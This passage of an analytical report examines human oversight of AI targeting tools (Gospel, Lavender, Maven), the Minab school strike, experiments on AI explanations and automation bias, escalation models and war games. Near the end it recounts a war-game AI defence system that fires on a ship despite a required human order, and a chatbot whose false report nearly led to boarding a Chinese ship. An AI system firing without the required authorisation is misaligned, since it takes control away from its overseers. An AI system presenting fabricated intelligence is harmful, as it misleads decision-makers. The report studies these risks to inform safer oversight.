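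How long reviewers can spend on each target depends on how many reviewers there are. If one is always on duty and 1,000 targets arrive in a day, each target gets about 86 seconds. Ten reviewers on duty, which takes 30 people working eight-hour shifts, could give each target a little over 14 minutes, or about seven if two people had to check every target separately. Work also arrives unevenly. If a quarter of the day's targets came up in the same hour, the ten reviewers would have 2.4 minutes for each, even with only one person checking each target.

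These figures cover only a last check. Armed forces prepare many targets before a war starts, and analysts may have studied a building for weeks. The last check then only has to find out whether anything has changed. Fourteen minutes may be enough for that if recent images are at hand, but 86 seconds is probably not.

The design of the software affects how people use the time they have. Talbert (2026) points out in *The Triage Trap* that approval becomes the default if approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, is more worried about options that never reach the commander. A system that searches thousands of images may show one building and leave out the other candidates and the option not to strike. Spending ten more minutes on that building would not reveal the missing options. Talbert distinguishes this from automation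 bias, in which people can see the alternatives but give them too little weight.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army used two systems in Gaza that greatly increased the number of possible targets. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender rates how likely people are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 in a single day, about half of which Israel had attacked.

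The best-known account of Lavender appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew its error rate was about 10 per cent. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The magazine also reported that the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

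The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that an attack was lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, consider the account of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Talbert also treats the reports as contested, but finds the pressures they describe familiar.

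Both explanations can be partly true. If commanders accept a lower level of confidence, the system marks more people, and the same staff then has less time for each. At 20 seconds a name, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes a name, the review would take more than 6,000 hours, or about 26 days for 30 people working eight hours a day. So even if the 20-second account is accurate, the army could have given each case much longer by assigning a modest number of people or accepting a delay.

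### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* It combines intelligence from many sources and lets staff plan strikes in one program. Before the war, Kahn and colleagues write, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This large gain in efficiency also leaves far fewer people handling each target who might notice that something is wrong.

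The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. By 11 March, American forces had hit 5,500 targets and Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Five people familiar with the matter told the Post that both countries were using Maven. The American total averages about 460 targets a day. If ten reviewers worked around the clock and divided the targets among them, they would have about 31 minutes for each one. The first day was probably much more hurried than this average.

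Accounts of what the AI did are less consistent. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer approves it. In all three accounts, AI helped determine where people looked.

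#### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Agahi puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. American planners had believed the site was part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base.

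By late July the Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry. According to a US official cited by Associated Press (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Cohen wrote in the CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that the investigating officer submitted a report in April. Analysts had finished two stages of damage assessment within a week and found the United States responsible. Commanders did not order the third stage, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. One official said that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage, but another source told CNN that both could have gone ahead.

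Information about the causes therefore comes mostly from anonymous officials, who blame old intelligence. US Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that an analyst had reportedly questioned the target as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating it. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures: a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not exchange data.

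Semafor's early account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, said that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photos. The newer photos showed added walls and a separate entrance. CNN later reported, citing sources, that databases carried warnings that information about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, but that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war.

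If that is right, time pressure contributed directly to the deaths. But the commanders had imposed much of it on themselves, because the United States chose when to attack. They could also have heeded the warnings without reviewing every target more slowly. Suppose the databases had flagged 100 of 1,000 targets as out of date. In 24 hours, ten reviewers could have spent an hour on each of those and still had more than nine minutes for each of the others. A single reviewer would have had time for only 24 of the flagged targets.

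None of this establishes that AI selected or misidentified the school. The New York Times reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software were to blame, but no published finding settles this. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten misidentified civilians. The military had followed the victims' car for about eight hours before the 2021 strike, so more time does not help much if people spend it confirming what they already believe. AI's most plausible role at Minab is indirect. It made it possible to attack so many sites at once, which may have increased the pressure to approve old targets without checking them again.

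In September, UN-backed experts cited the school strike at Minab among possible American war crimes, according to the Associated Press report *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. On 16 September, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI in general, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), with a Democratic and a Republican co-chair. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control because AI shortens the time in which people can intervene, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The witnesses came from research institutes and groups such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and the list included nobody from the Pentagon. The hearing therefore shows what informed critics fear, but it could not establish what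 happened at Minab.

### How a mistaken strike can widen a conflict

The Minab strike is evidence about errors in choosing targets. It is much weaker evidence about escalation between states, because the United States and Israel had already decided to go to war when the missile hit. A strike that hits exactly what it was aimed at can start a much larger war, and even terrible mistakes don't always widen one.

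A mistake becomes an escalation when it crosses a line that matters to the other side. Suppose that one strike in 1,000 does so by accident, for instance by killing a foreign leader or hitting a neutral country's ship. At 50 strikes a day, the chance of at least one such accident on the first day is about 5 per cent. At 1,000 strikes a day, it is 63 per cent. Even if AI halved the error rate, the chance at the higher pace would be 39 per cent, so AI can make each strike safer but still make the first day of a war more dangerous by increasing the number of strikes.

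The opponent also has to decide whether the strike was a mistake. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and relied on databases that did not show the embassy at its current address. An intelligence officer's doubts about the target did not stop the strike. China rejected the explanation that the bombing was an accident, crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, and Beijing suspended military contacts. The United States apologised, sent an envoy about six weeks later with a detailed account, and paid compensation. The two governments were not fighting each other, so they had weeks to calm the dispute.

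A crisis between armed opponents may not allow weeks to find a mistake. In the naval confrontation, suppose the software lists a coastal radar as part of the enemy's air defences, and a reviewer with 86 seconds to decide approves the strike. The radar also sends data to the enemy's nuclear warning system. When it stops transmitting, the enemy's leader may have only minutes to judge whether the attacker hit it by mistake or to blind the country before a nuclear attack. The attacker could help by admitting the mistake, but its officers may not yet know they have made one.

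## Whether explanations help people decide in minutes

A reviewer with 86 seconds might use them better if the software explained its recommendation. Researchers have tested many kinds of explanations, mostly on students and online volunteers. In several of these experiments, explanations made people agree with the software more often but did not help them notice its mistakes. In a crisis, an explanation is most likely to help if it points to a fact the reviewer can check in the time available.

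### Six explanations of one missile warning

Suppose in the naval confrontation a satellite detects heat at one of the enemy's coastal missile sites. From a single image, the software estimates an 80 per cent probability that a missile is heading for the fleet, and it recommends striking the remaining launchers before they fire. If the heat comes from a fire, that strike will start a war. The display could explain the warning in six ways.

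| Kind of explanation | What the display shows | What the commander still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | The image, its time and the satellite that took it | How the software got from heat to a missile |
| Main factors | Brightness 50%, location 30%, recent launcher movements 20% | Whether a fire would have produced the same list |
| Change that would reverse the advice | If the heat had stayed in one place: 17%, wait | Whether the heat has moved |
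| Similar past cases | Three test launches and a fuel fire | What a real attack looks like, since the records contain none |
| Confidence figure | 80% | What base rate the software assumed |
| Written reasoning | A paragraph arguing that the heat, the site and the movements point to a launch | Whether these points really produced the estimate |

A list of main factors can look convincing even when the answer is absurd. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes two nearly identical heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One marked the areas that an image-recognition system had counted as evidence for a husky, and the other marked those it had counted as evidence for a flute.

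*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "counterfactual" for explanations that show how the output would change if the input were different. A commander can use these to decide what to check, as long as someone can find out the fact in question. It would not help to learn that the estimate would fall if the enemy's leader did not intend to attack, because the commander could not check the leader's intent.

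Written reasoning is the easiest to read and can include the other five, but the hint experiments showed that it may leave out what influenced the answer.

None of the six shows what the enemy would do after the strike. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes three levels of explanation, which cover the system's goals and proposed actions, its reasoning, and the predicted outcomes of following the advice. For a first strike, the third level would depend on predicting the enemy's reaction, and software is worst at that kind of prediction.

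### How to tell whether an explanation works

A good explanation makes people reject wrong advice more often without making them reject right advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) therefore scores people separately on accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) instead measures an explanation's value as the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. That single number is useful, but it can rise even when people become worse at rejecting wrong advice, which is dangerous.

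Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right. Without an explanation, people accept 72 of the right ones and reject six of the ten wrong ones, so they decide correctly 78 times. With a persuasive explanation, they accept 86 of the right ones but reject only two of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly 88 times. Accuracy rises by ten points, but people now follow eight wrong recommendations instead of four. This might be worthwhile for software that plans supply routes, but not if each wrong recommendation is to launch an unnecessary attack.

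Asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions, as the title of *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) suggests. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) describes experiments for the US National Intelligence University in which people reported relying more on an AI when it gave fuller explanations, but their actual reliance did not increase.

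### Explanations that increased agreement

An early comparison, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, 2020), found that people usually decided better with an AI's prediction than without one. It found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation helped further.

Explanations written by language models have not clearly done better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70 per cent of the time, and some people also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

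The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and much of the increase across the explanation groups came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase agreement further, but they slowed people down, even though timing began only once the full text was on the screen. The researchers had not planned the analyses of wrong predictions and speed in advance, so these two results are less certain than the one on accuracy.

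An Australian experiment came closer to military work. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with 25 seconds per choice. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. The table gives the results for students who saw no confidence labels.

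| | Brief explanation | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for correct decisions | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Overall accuracy rose from about 82 to 86.5 per cent, and the students decided faster and trusted the software more. But they were almost no better at catching its errors, although the full display contained what they needed to find them. For example, if the software had ignored rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph.

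The other students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. The labels were accurate, but they did not improve decisions overall. When confidence was high, students accepted correct advice more often (91 per cent, compared with 87) but rejected wrong advice less often (64 per cent, compared with 74). A commander who sees a high confidence figure is likely to react in the same way, so errors made with high confidence would be the hardest to stop. However, Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which information about a prediction's uncertainty did improve decisions.

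### Whether people check what they are shown

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes a German experiment on how much attention people pay to explanations. The researchers analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Each person decided alone, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and could then change the answer. People took 1.9 times as long over the final answer when the most important data was highlighted as when they saw a suggestion alone. They took 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with a written explanation.

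Some people received an explanation with a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of them missed it. They had already chosen the answer that the AI suggested, so they had little reason to read on. People spent about twice as long on the AI's suggestion when it disagreed with them. A commander who already expects an attack may therefore pay the least attention to the AI's reasons when it warns of one.

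The written explanations strongly persuaded people with no experience of AI. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched 76.7 per cent of the time if the AI was right and 73.3 per cent if it was wrong. People with AI experience were better at telling the difference, switching 51.1 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong, but they also rejected nearly half of the corrections they needed. These figures come from small subgroups. Across all groups, 72.3 per cent of final answers were right, no better than if people had always followed the AI.

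Explanations have helped people tell right advice from wrong in some experiments. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes one in which a more transparent display led people to accept more right proposals and reject more wrong ones. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice. They suggest that people engage with an explanation when the benefit outweighs the effort, which gives designers a reason to make checking as easy as possible. The Australian students had to compare symbols on a map with three graphs to find an error, but could accept the advice with one click. If the display had marked the missing rain symbol in red, they would not have had to make the comparison themselves.

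If people weigh effort against benefit, they should check more carefully when more is at stake. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Raising the Stakes*, people with more to lose took longer, and there was a trend, though only a trend, towards following wrong advice more often. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students could choose how much explanation to see. They asked for the fuller version on 41 per cent of missions, and no more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make them more accurate. Hood, by contrast, found that experienced professionals decided more accurately when they could choose, whichever level they picked. Experience may help people judge when they need more detail.

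Showing only the system's analysis, without a recommendation, may also encourage people to check it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Without a recommendation, the students were better at telling whether the system's information was correct, but they chose the right vehicle less often and took longer.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

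Some interfaces make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though participants liked them less. Mastrianni and colleagues warn that deciding first can make people less likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong.

Their own experiment shows both effects. They asked 35 clinicians to decide, under time limits, whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a simulated AI summarised the findings as they came in and made a recommendation at the end. The clinicians decided correctly about 55 per cent of the time without help and about 66 per cent of the time with the summary and recommendation. In a third of the decisions where the AI was due to make a recommendation,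 they answered and moved on before it appeared.

When clinicians did see a recommendation after answering, they rarely changed their minds. They corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers after a right recommendation, and abandoned only 2 of 31 right answers after a wrong one. Deciding first protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using most of the good advice. In the missile example, a commander who had first concluded that the heat was a fire would be hard to push into a needless strike, but might also dismiss a real attack.

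### What changes when time is short

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to make the same kind of vehicle choice. People used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds. A fuller explanation improved their decisions but did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

Time pressure can also make mistakes larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI.

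Mastrianni and colleagues compare two experiments on time pressure. In one, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to depart from it when it was wrong. In the other, people decided first, and those with less time were less likely to change their own answer. In both, time pressure made people more likely to keep the answer that came first. A headquarters that wants an independent judgement from its commander therefore has to ask for it before showing the software's estimate, especially when time is short.

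#### A four-minute reason and a one-minute fact

Suppose the commander has three minutes left to decide on the missile warning. The written reasoning cites a dozen reports that would take four minutes to check. A measure in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expresses time pressure as the share of the required time that is missing:

(time required − time available) ÷ time required = (4 − 3) ÷ 4 = 25 per cent

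The commander can read the software's explanation but cannot finish checking it in the time available, so it can change only how much the commander trusts the software. If the software could write an equally convincing explanation for a fire, its explanation is not evidence of an attack. The estimated probability of an attack should stay at 80 per cent, even if the commander feels more certain after reading the explanation.

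The counterfactual explanation identifies one fact to check, which is whether the heat has moved. A missile leaves its launcher within seconds, while a fire stays where it is. Asking the satellite's operators to look at the next few images takes one minute, which leaves two for the decision. Suppose they recognise movement in 95 per cent of real launches and wrongly report it for 5 per cent of fires. The probability of an attack then rises to 99 per cent if they see movement and falls to 17 per cent if they don't, which is well below the 60 per cent threshold for a strike in the earlier example.

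Of 100 such warnings, 80 would be real and 20 false. A commander who followed the advice without the check would strike all 100 times. With the check, the commander would avoid 19 of the 20 unnecessary strikes but would mistakenly hold back in four of the 80 real attacks. Under the losses assumed earlier (100 for waiting and being attacked, 60 for any first strike), the check lowers the expected loss per warning from 60 to about 50.

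This example depends on someone having found the right fact in advance. Engineers and officers could find such facts in peacetime by listing the innocent causes of each type of alert and the quickest way to rule each one out. They would also need to make sure the operators answer the phone.

### The dispute over whether military AI must be explainable

Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, writes that both the Red Cross and the Pentagon treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI, but thinks its value for people in combat is easy to exaggerate. Engineers can use explanations to find faults before and after a mission. During the mission, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a complete one may take too long to read. Explanations might also do harm if commanders come to believe that anyone with general training can supervise an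 explainable system.

In Wood's view, users need to be able to predict the system's behaviour, which they learn to do by training with it. He compares them to handlers of military dogs, who cannot read a dog's mind but know from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might be much better than a handler at explaining how dogs behave in general, but worse at predicting what the handler's dog will do.

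Wood is writing mainly about weapons, but the experiments on advice give his warning some support, because explanations often increased people's agreement with the advice without helping them detect errors. His example of Iran Air Flight 655 is less convincing. He argues that the aircraft was shot down because of a failure of teamwork and communication, not because of opaque software. Yet if the *Vincennes* crew's shared display had shown that the aircraft was climbing, that one piece of source data might have helped them more than any explanation of how the software worked.

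People who demand reasons are often concerned with responsibility. Kovite quotes Liz O'Sullivan, who quit her job in protest at her company's military AI work. O'Sullivan argued that being unable to say why a weapon killed someone is unacceptable "morally, legally, or practically". An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the fear of a "responsibility gap", in which soldiers take less care because they can blame the machine. Explanations would not necessarily close this gap, since an officer can use the software's reasons as an excuse as easily as its recommendation. But an inquiry could at least ask which of those reasons the officer had checked.

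Stating a reason can also expose a mistake, but this helps only if someone has the time and authority to act on it. Before American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. According to Kovite, the reply was that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. This reasoning depended on the crew having the right building, which was in doubt. The flaw was open to challenge, but the attack went ahead.

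#### Decisions with no track record

Wood's argument is strongest where people have watched a system work many times, as a dog handler has watched a dog in hundreds of situations. No commander has that much experience with software advising on real first strikes. Exercises cannot replace that experience, because their designers make up how the enemy behaves.

People may also draw the wrong lessons from practice. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded a carrier group in a naval game, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and waited up to seven minutes to learn the final result. They often failed to identify which decisions had caused a bad result, and blamed the wrong adviser. In a real crisis, a commander who struck first might never learn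 whether the enemy had been about to attack.

A commander who is given reasons for the software's advice can verify that launchers have left their base, but not how often such a move comes before an attack. A list of the main factors behind the advice would only show what the software had learned from simulations. Explanations could still make officers less wary of the advice, as they did in the Israeli targeting experiments, without giving them better grounds for trust.

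The missile example suggests that each side is right about a different part of the warning. Missile tests give satellite operators a track record in recognising launches, so reliability and training can justify trusting a report that a missile has been launched. The commander needs to see the sources and assumptions behind any inference from a launch to the enemy's purpose, or from preparations to a coming attack, because no track record can replace them. If nobody can check any of them in the time left, the most useful explanation is a plain statement that the estimate rests on an assumption.

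Designers could go further and have the software give no estimate when it lacks a sound basis for one. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes withholds its advice on personal finance. People who considered themselves experts became more willing to follow the advice it did give, while others tended to become less willing. Senior officers would probably consider themselves experts, so withholding weak estimates could make them more receptive to the remaining ones. That would be dangerous if the software withheld the wrong estimates.

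## How machine advice on both sides can worsen or calm a crisis

In the naval confrontation, the enemy also has commanders and probably its own software. Anything one side does on its system's advice becomes data for the other side's system. In this way, two governments that want to avoid a war could frighten each other into one. But better information could also show both that no attack is coming.

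### The fear of being struck first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the classic treatment of this problem, the American economist Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides' fears could reinforce each other until one attacked, even if neither had wanted to. His example is a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that nobody fires, but either may shoot in case the other is about to.

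In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) values peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. Each side might still attack through error or irrationality, and both know how likely that is. With these values, the strike threshold described earlier is 50 per cent, so striking first is better than waiting only if the other side's chance of doing so is higher than that. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking through error or irrationality, neither attacks deliberately. If that chance is 80 per cent for one side, both do.

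When both players calculate like this, fear of the other's fear doesn't make a strike more likely. Either the original risk is high enough to justify a strike, or both can see that it isn't. But fear does build up between people who act on their nerves. The homeowner's nervousness makes the burglar more nervous and more likely to shoot, which frightens the homeowner further.

Software that calculates may not put states in the safer of these situations, because Schelling's result depends on each side knowing how likely the other is to attack by mistake. If a state relies on an opaque system, its own officers may not know how likely their side is to do so, and the enemy will know even less.

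### How precautions become evidence of an attack

Suppose neither government plans to attack, but each side's AI system initially estimates a 5 per cent chance that the other will. Both systems treat any military precaution as three times as likely before an attack as at other times.

| Step | Precaution | Effect on the other side's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The commander's ships leave port | Enemy's rises from 5% to 14% |
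| 2 | The enemy's launchers leave their base | Commander's rises from 5% to 14% |
| 3 | The commander's side puts bombers on alert | Enemy's rises from 14% to 32% |
| 4 | The enemy loads live missiles | Commander's rises from 14% to 32% |
| 5 | The commander's side moves families away from a naval base | Enemy's rises from 32% to 59% |
| 6 | The enemy's submarines put to sea | Commander's rises from 32% to 59% |
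| 7 | The commander's side flies more surveillance missions | Enemy's rises from 59% to 81% |

The last figure is above the 60 per cent threshold from the earlier strike example, so the enemy's system now recommends striking first. Every step was defensive, and neither side has learned anything about the other's plans.

The factor of three may be right for launchers that leave their base on a quiet day, but it is too high for launchers that leave an hour after the other side's ships have sailed, because a frightened government would probably move them anyway. Suppose a government that plans an attack is 90 per cent likely to reply in this way, and one that doesn't is 75 per cent likely to. Each reply then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.2. Even if the first departure from port still tripled the odds, the enemy's estimate of the chance of an attack would end at about 21 per cent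 instead of 81.

To make this correction, the software needs a record of what its own side has been doing. An intelligence system may not have one, because armed forces guard their plans closely. Officers without software can make the same mistake, but they can ask what their own fleet has been doing.

### What AI adds to the danger

Software could take both sides through those seven steps in an hour instead of a week. Schelling also considered a game in which the players take turns and each turn carries a small chance of a mistaken attack. If that chance is 2 per cent, the risk that the enemy attacks by mistake exceeds 50 per cent after 35 of its turns. That takes two and a half weeks if the enemy acts twice a day, and less than six hours if it acts every ten minutes. A player who foresaw this would do better to attack at the first opportunity. However, speed adds danger in this game only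 if each turn brings its own risk. If mistakes happen at a steady rate per day, taking more turns each day does not make them more likely.

Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, cites a comparison with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Trading programs reacted to one another, and the Dow Jones index fell nearly 9 per cent within minutes, then recovered within the hour. An automatic five-second pause on a futures exchange helped to stop the fall, but nobody can pause a war in this way. The comparison fits automated weapons better than advice, because advice moves a crisis at machine speed only if people approve it almost without thinking.

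A state may want its enemy to believe that its response is automatic. Keating describes a thought experiment from a 2019 paper by Michael Horowitz, in which President Kennedy enforces the 1962 blockade of Cuba with a system programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to get through. Soviet leaders might have believed this threat more readily than a human one, because Kennedy could not lose his nerve. Schelling made a similar point about an imaginary box that might start a war on any given day until the enemy gives way. The more automatic the box, the less the enemy gains by testing its owner's will. But the threat works only if the enemy knows what sets the system off, which armed forces usually keep secret. The system could also misidentify a ship and fire by mistake.

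Each side also has reasons to deceive or disable the other's software. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, told Keating that false data could push leaders into a quick decision. In the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, misinformation flooded social media in both countries and drove them towards more aggressive positions. An attack on the software may not calm an enemy, though, because a system that loses half its sensors has less evidence of ordinary activity to weigh against alarming signs, and the loss is itself an alarming sign.

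#### Conventional attacks that touch nuclear forces

Conventional and nuclear forces are entangled when they share missiles, bases, radars or communications, so that an attack on one also threatens the other. China, for example, has missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. The Soviet system Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", shows the danger. Once switched on, it checked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then for a working link to the leadership. If it found an explosion and no link, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. A conventional strike on communications would have met the second condition.

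AI advice could make such accidents more likely by ranking targets and weapons on military grounds alone. Stephen Herzog, a specialist in nuclear weapons policy, gave Keating an example in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. The software then recommends firing from a submarine near the Chinese coast because it can hit the target sooner. China's leaders would have seconds instead of minutes to judge whether the missile was nuclear. Hirsh (2025) reports in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that experts worry most that decisions about nuclear and conventional targets are becoming harder to keep apart.

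#### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, which came from four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts, and its answer wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and found the error.

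One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that it could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have taken many more mistakes. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and the dispute stayed diplomatic. But China had agreed to that inspection, and an armed boarding in wartime would have been much more dangerous.

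The officials who stopped the operation could check the report because the ship was not about to attack anyone, so waiting carried little risk. In the naval confrontation, the commander could not rule out an imminent attack.

### Crisis games with human players

Proud Prophet, an American war game of 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) credits the game with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Two more recent sets of war games put people in crises that involved AI.

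CSIS, a Washington research institute, ran a randomised experiment in early 2023 and described it in *Algorithmic Stability*. All 29 players had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. One group knew how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated the crisis regardless of what the players did. The second round began with missile strikes on Orange that killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple hit Green's satellites, warning radars and air bases.

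When responding militarily to the large attack in the last round, players who knew Purple's capabilities chose limited strikes, while those who didn't responded more aggressively, though still with conventional force. There was a hint of this difference in the first round, when the better-informed group chose the mildest options ten times and the other group only four. The two groups did not differ significantly in the mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures they chose, how forceful their first responses were, what they wanted to target or how they judged the nuclear risk.

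The CSIS experiment can't show whether AI is inherently escalatory, though CSIS sees the results as evidence against that view. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing about the rival's AI, not the effect of the AI itself. With about 15 players in each group, only very large differences were likely to reach statistical significance. The one significant difference came from at least six comparisons. If these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. CSIS calls for more players and a version in which the rival has no AI.

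In discussion, players who knew little about Purple's AI wanted more surveillance to find out how it worked, even though they realised that the AI might misread the surveillance. The same kind of precaution raised the enemy's estimate from 59 to 81 per cent in the table. Some players expected software to give calm advice because wars are rare in its training data. That may be true of a system with a realistic base rate, but not of one that its designers have adjusted never to miss an attack. Others worried that if they cut Purple's communications, its software would keep giving advice based on old data.

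#### The Hoover games on Taiwan

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war gaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has run games on AI and crisis escalation for several years. Keating took part in one in autumn 2025 with political staff and China specialists. They played senior Chinese military leaders advising President Xi Jinping during a standoff over Taiwan. A naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the fleet's defences and fire at threats. The system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests, so if it classified 40 ships and aircraft a day, it would make about two mistakes.

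Keating's team switched the system on but required a human order before it could fire. All the other groups did the same and kept that requirement however far the crisis escalated. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing several people, and the two countries came close to war.

The script had the system fire despite the cautious setting the players had chosen, so the malfunction is not evidence of how often such systems fail. The players' choice is more informative, and it fits the wariness that Israeli personnel and American officers showed in the studies described earlier.

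### The case that AI advice makes crises safer

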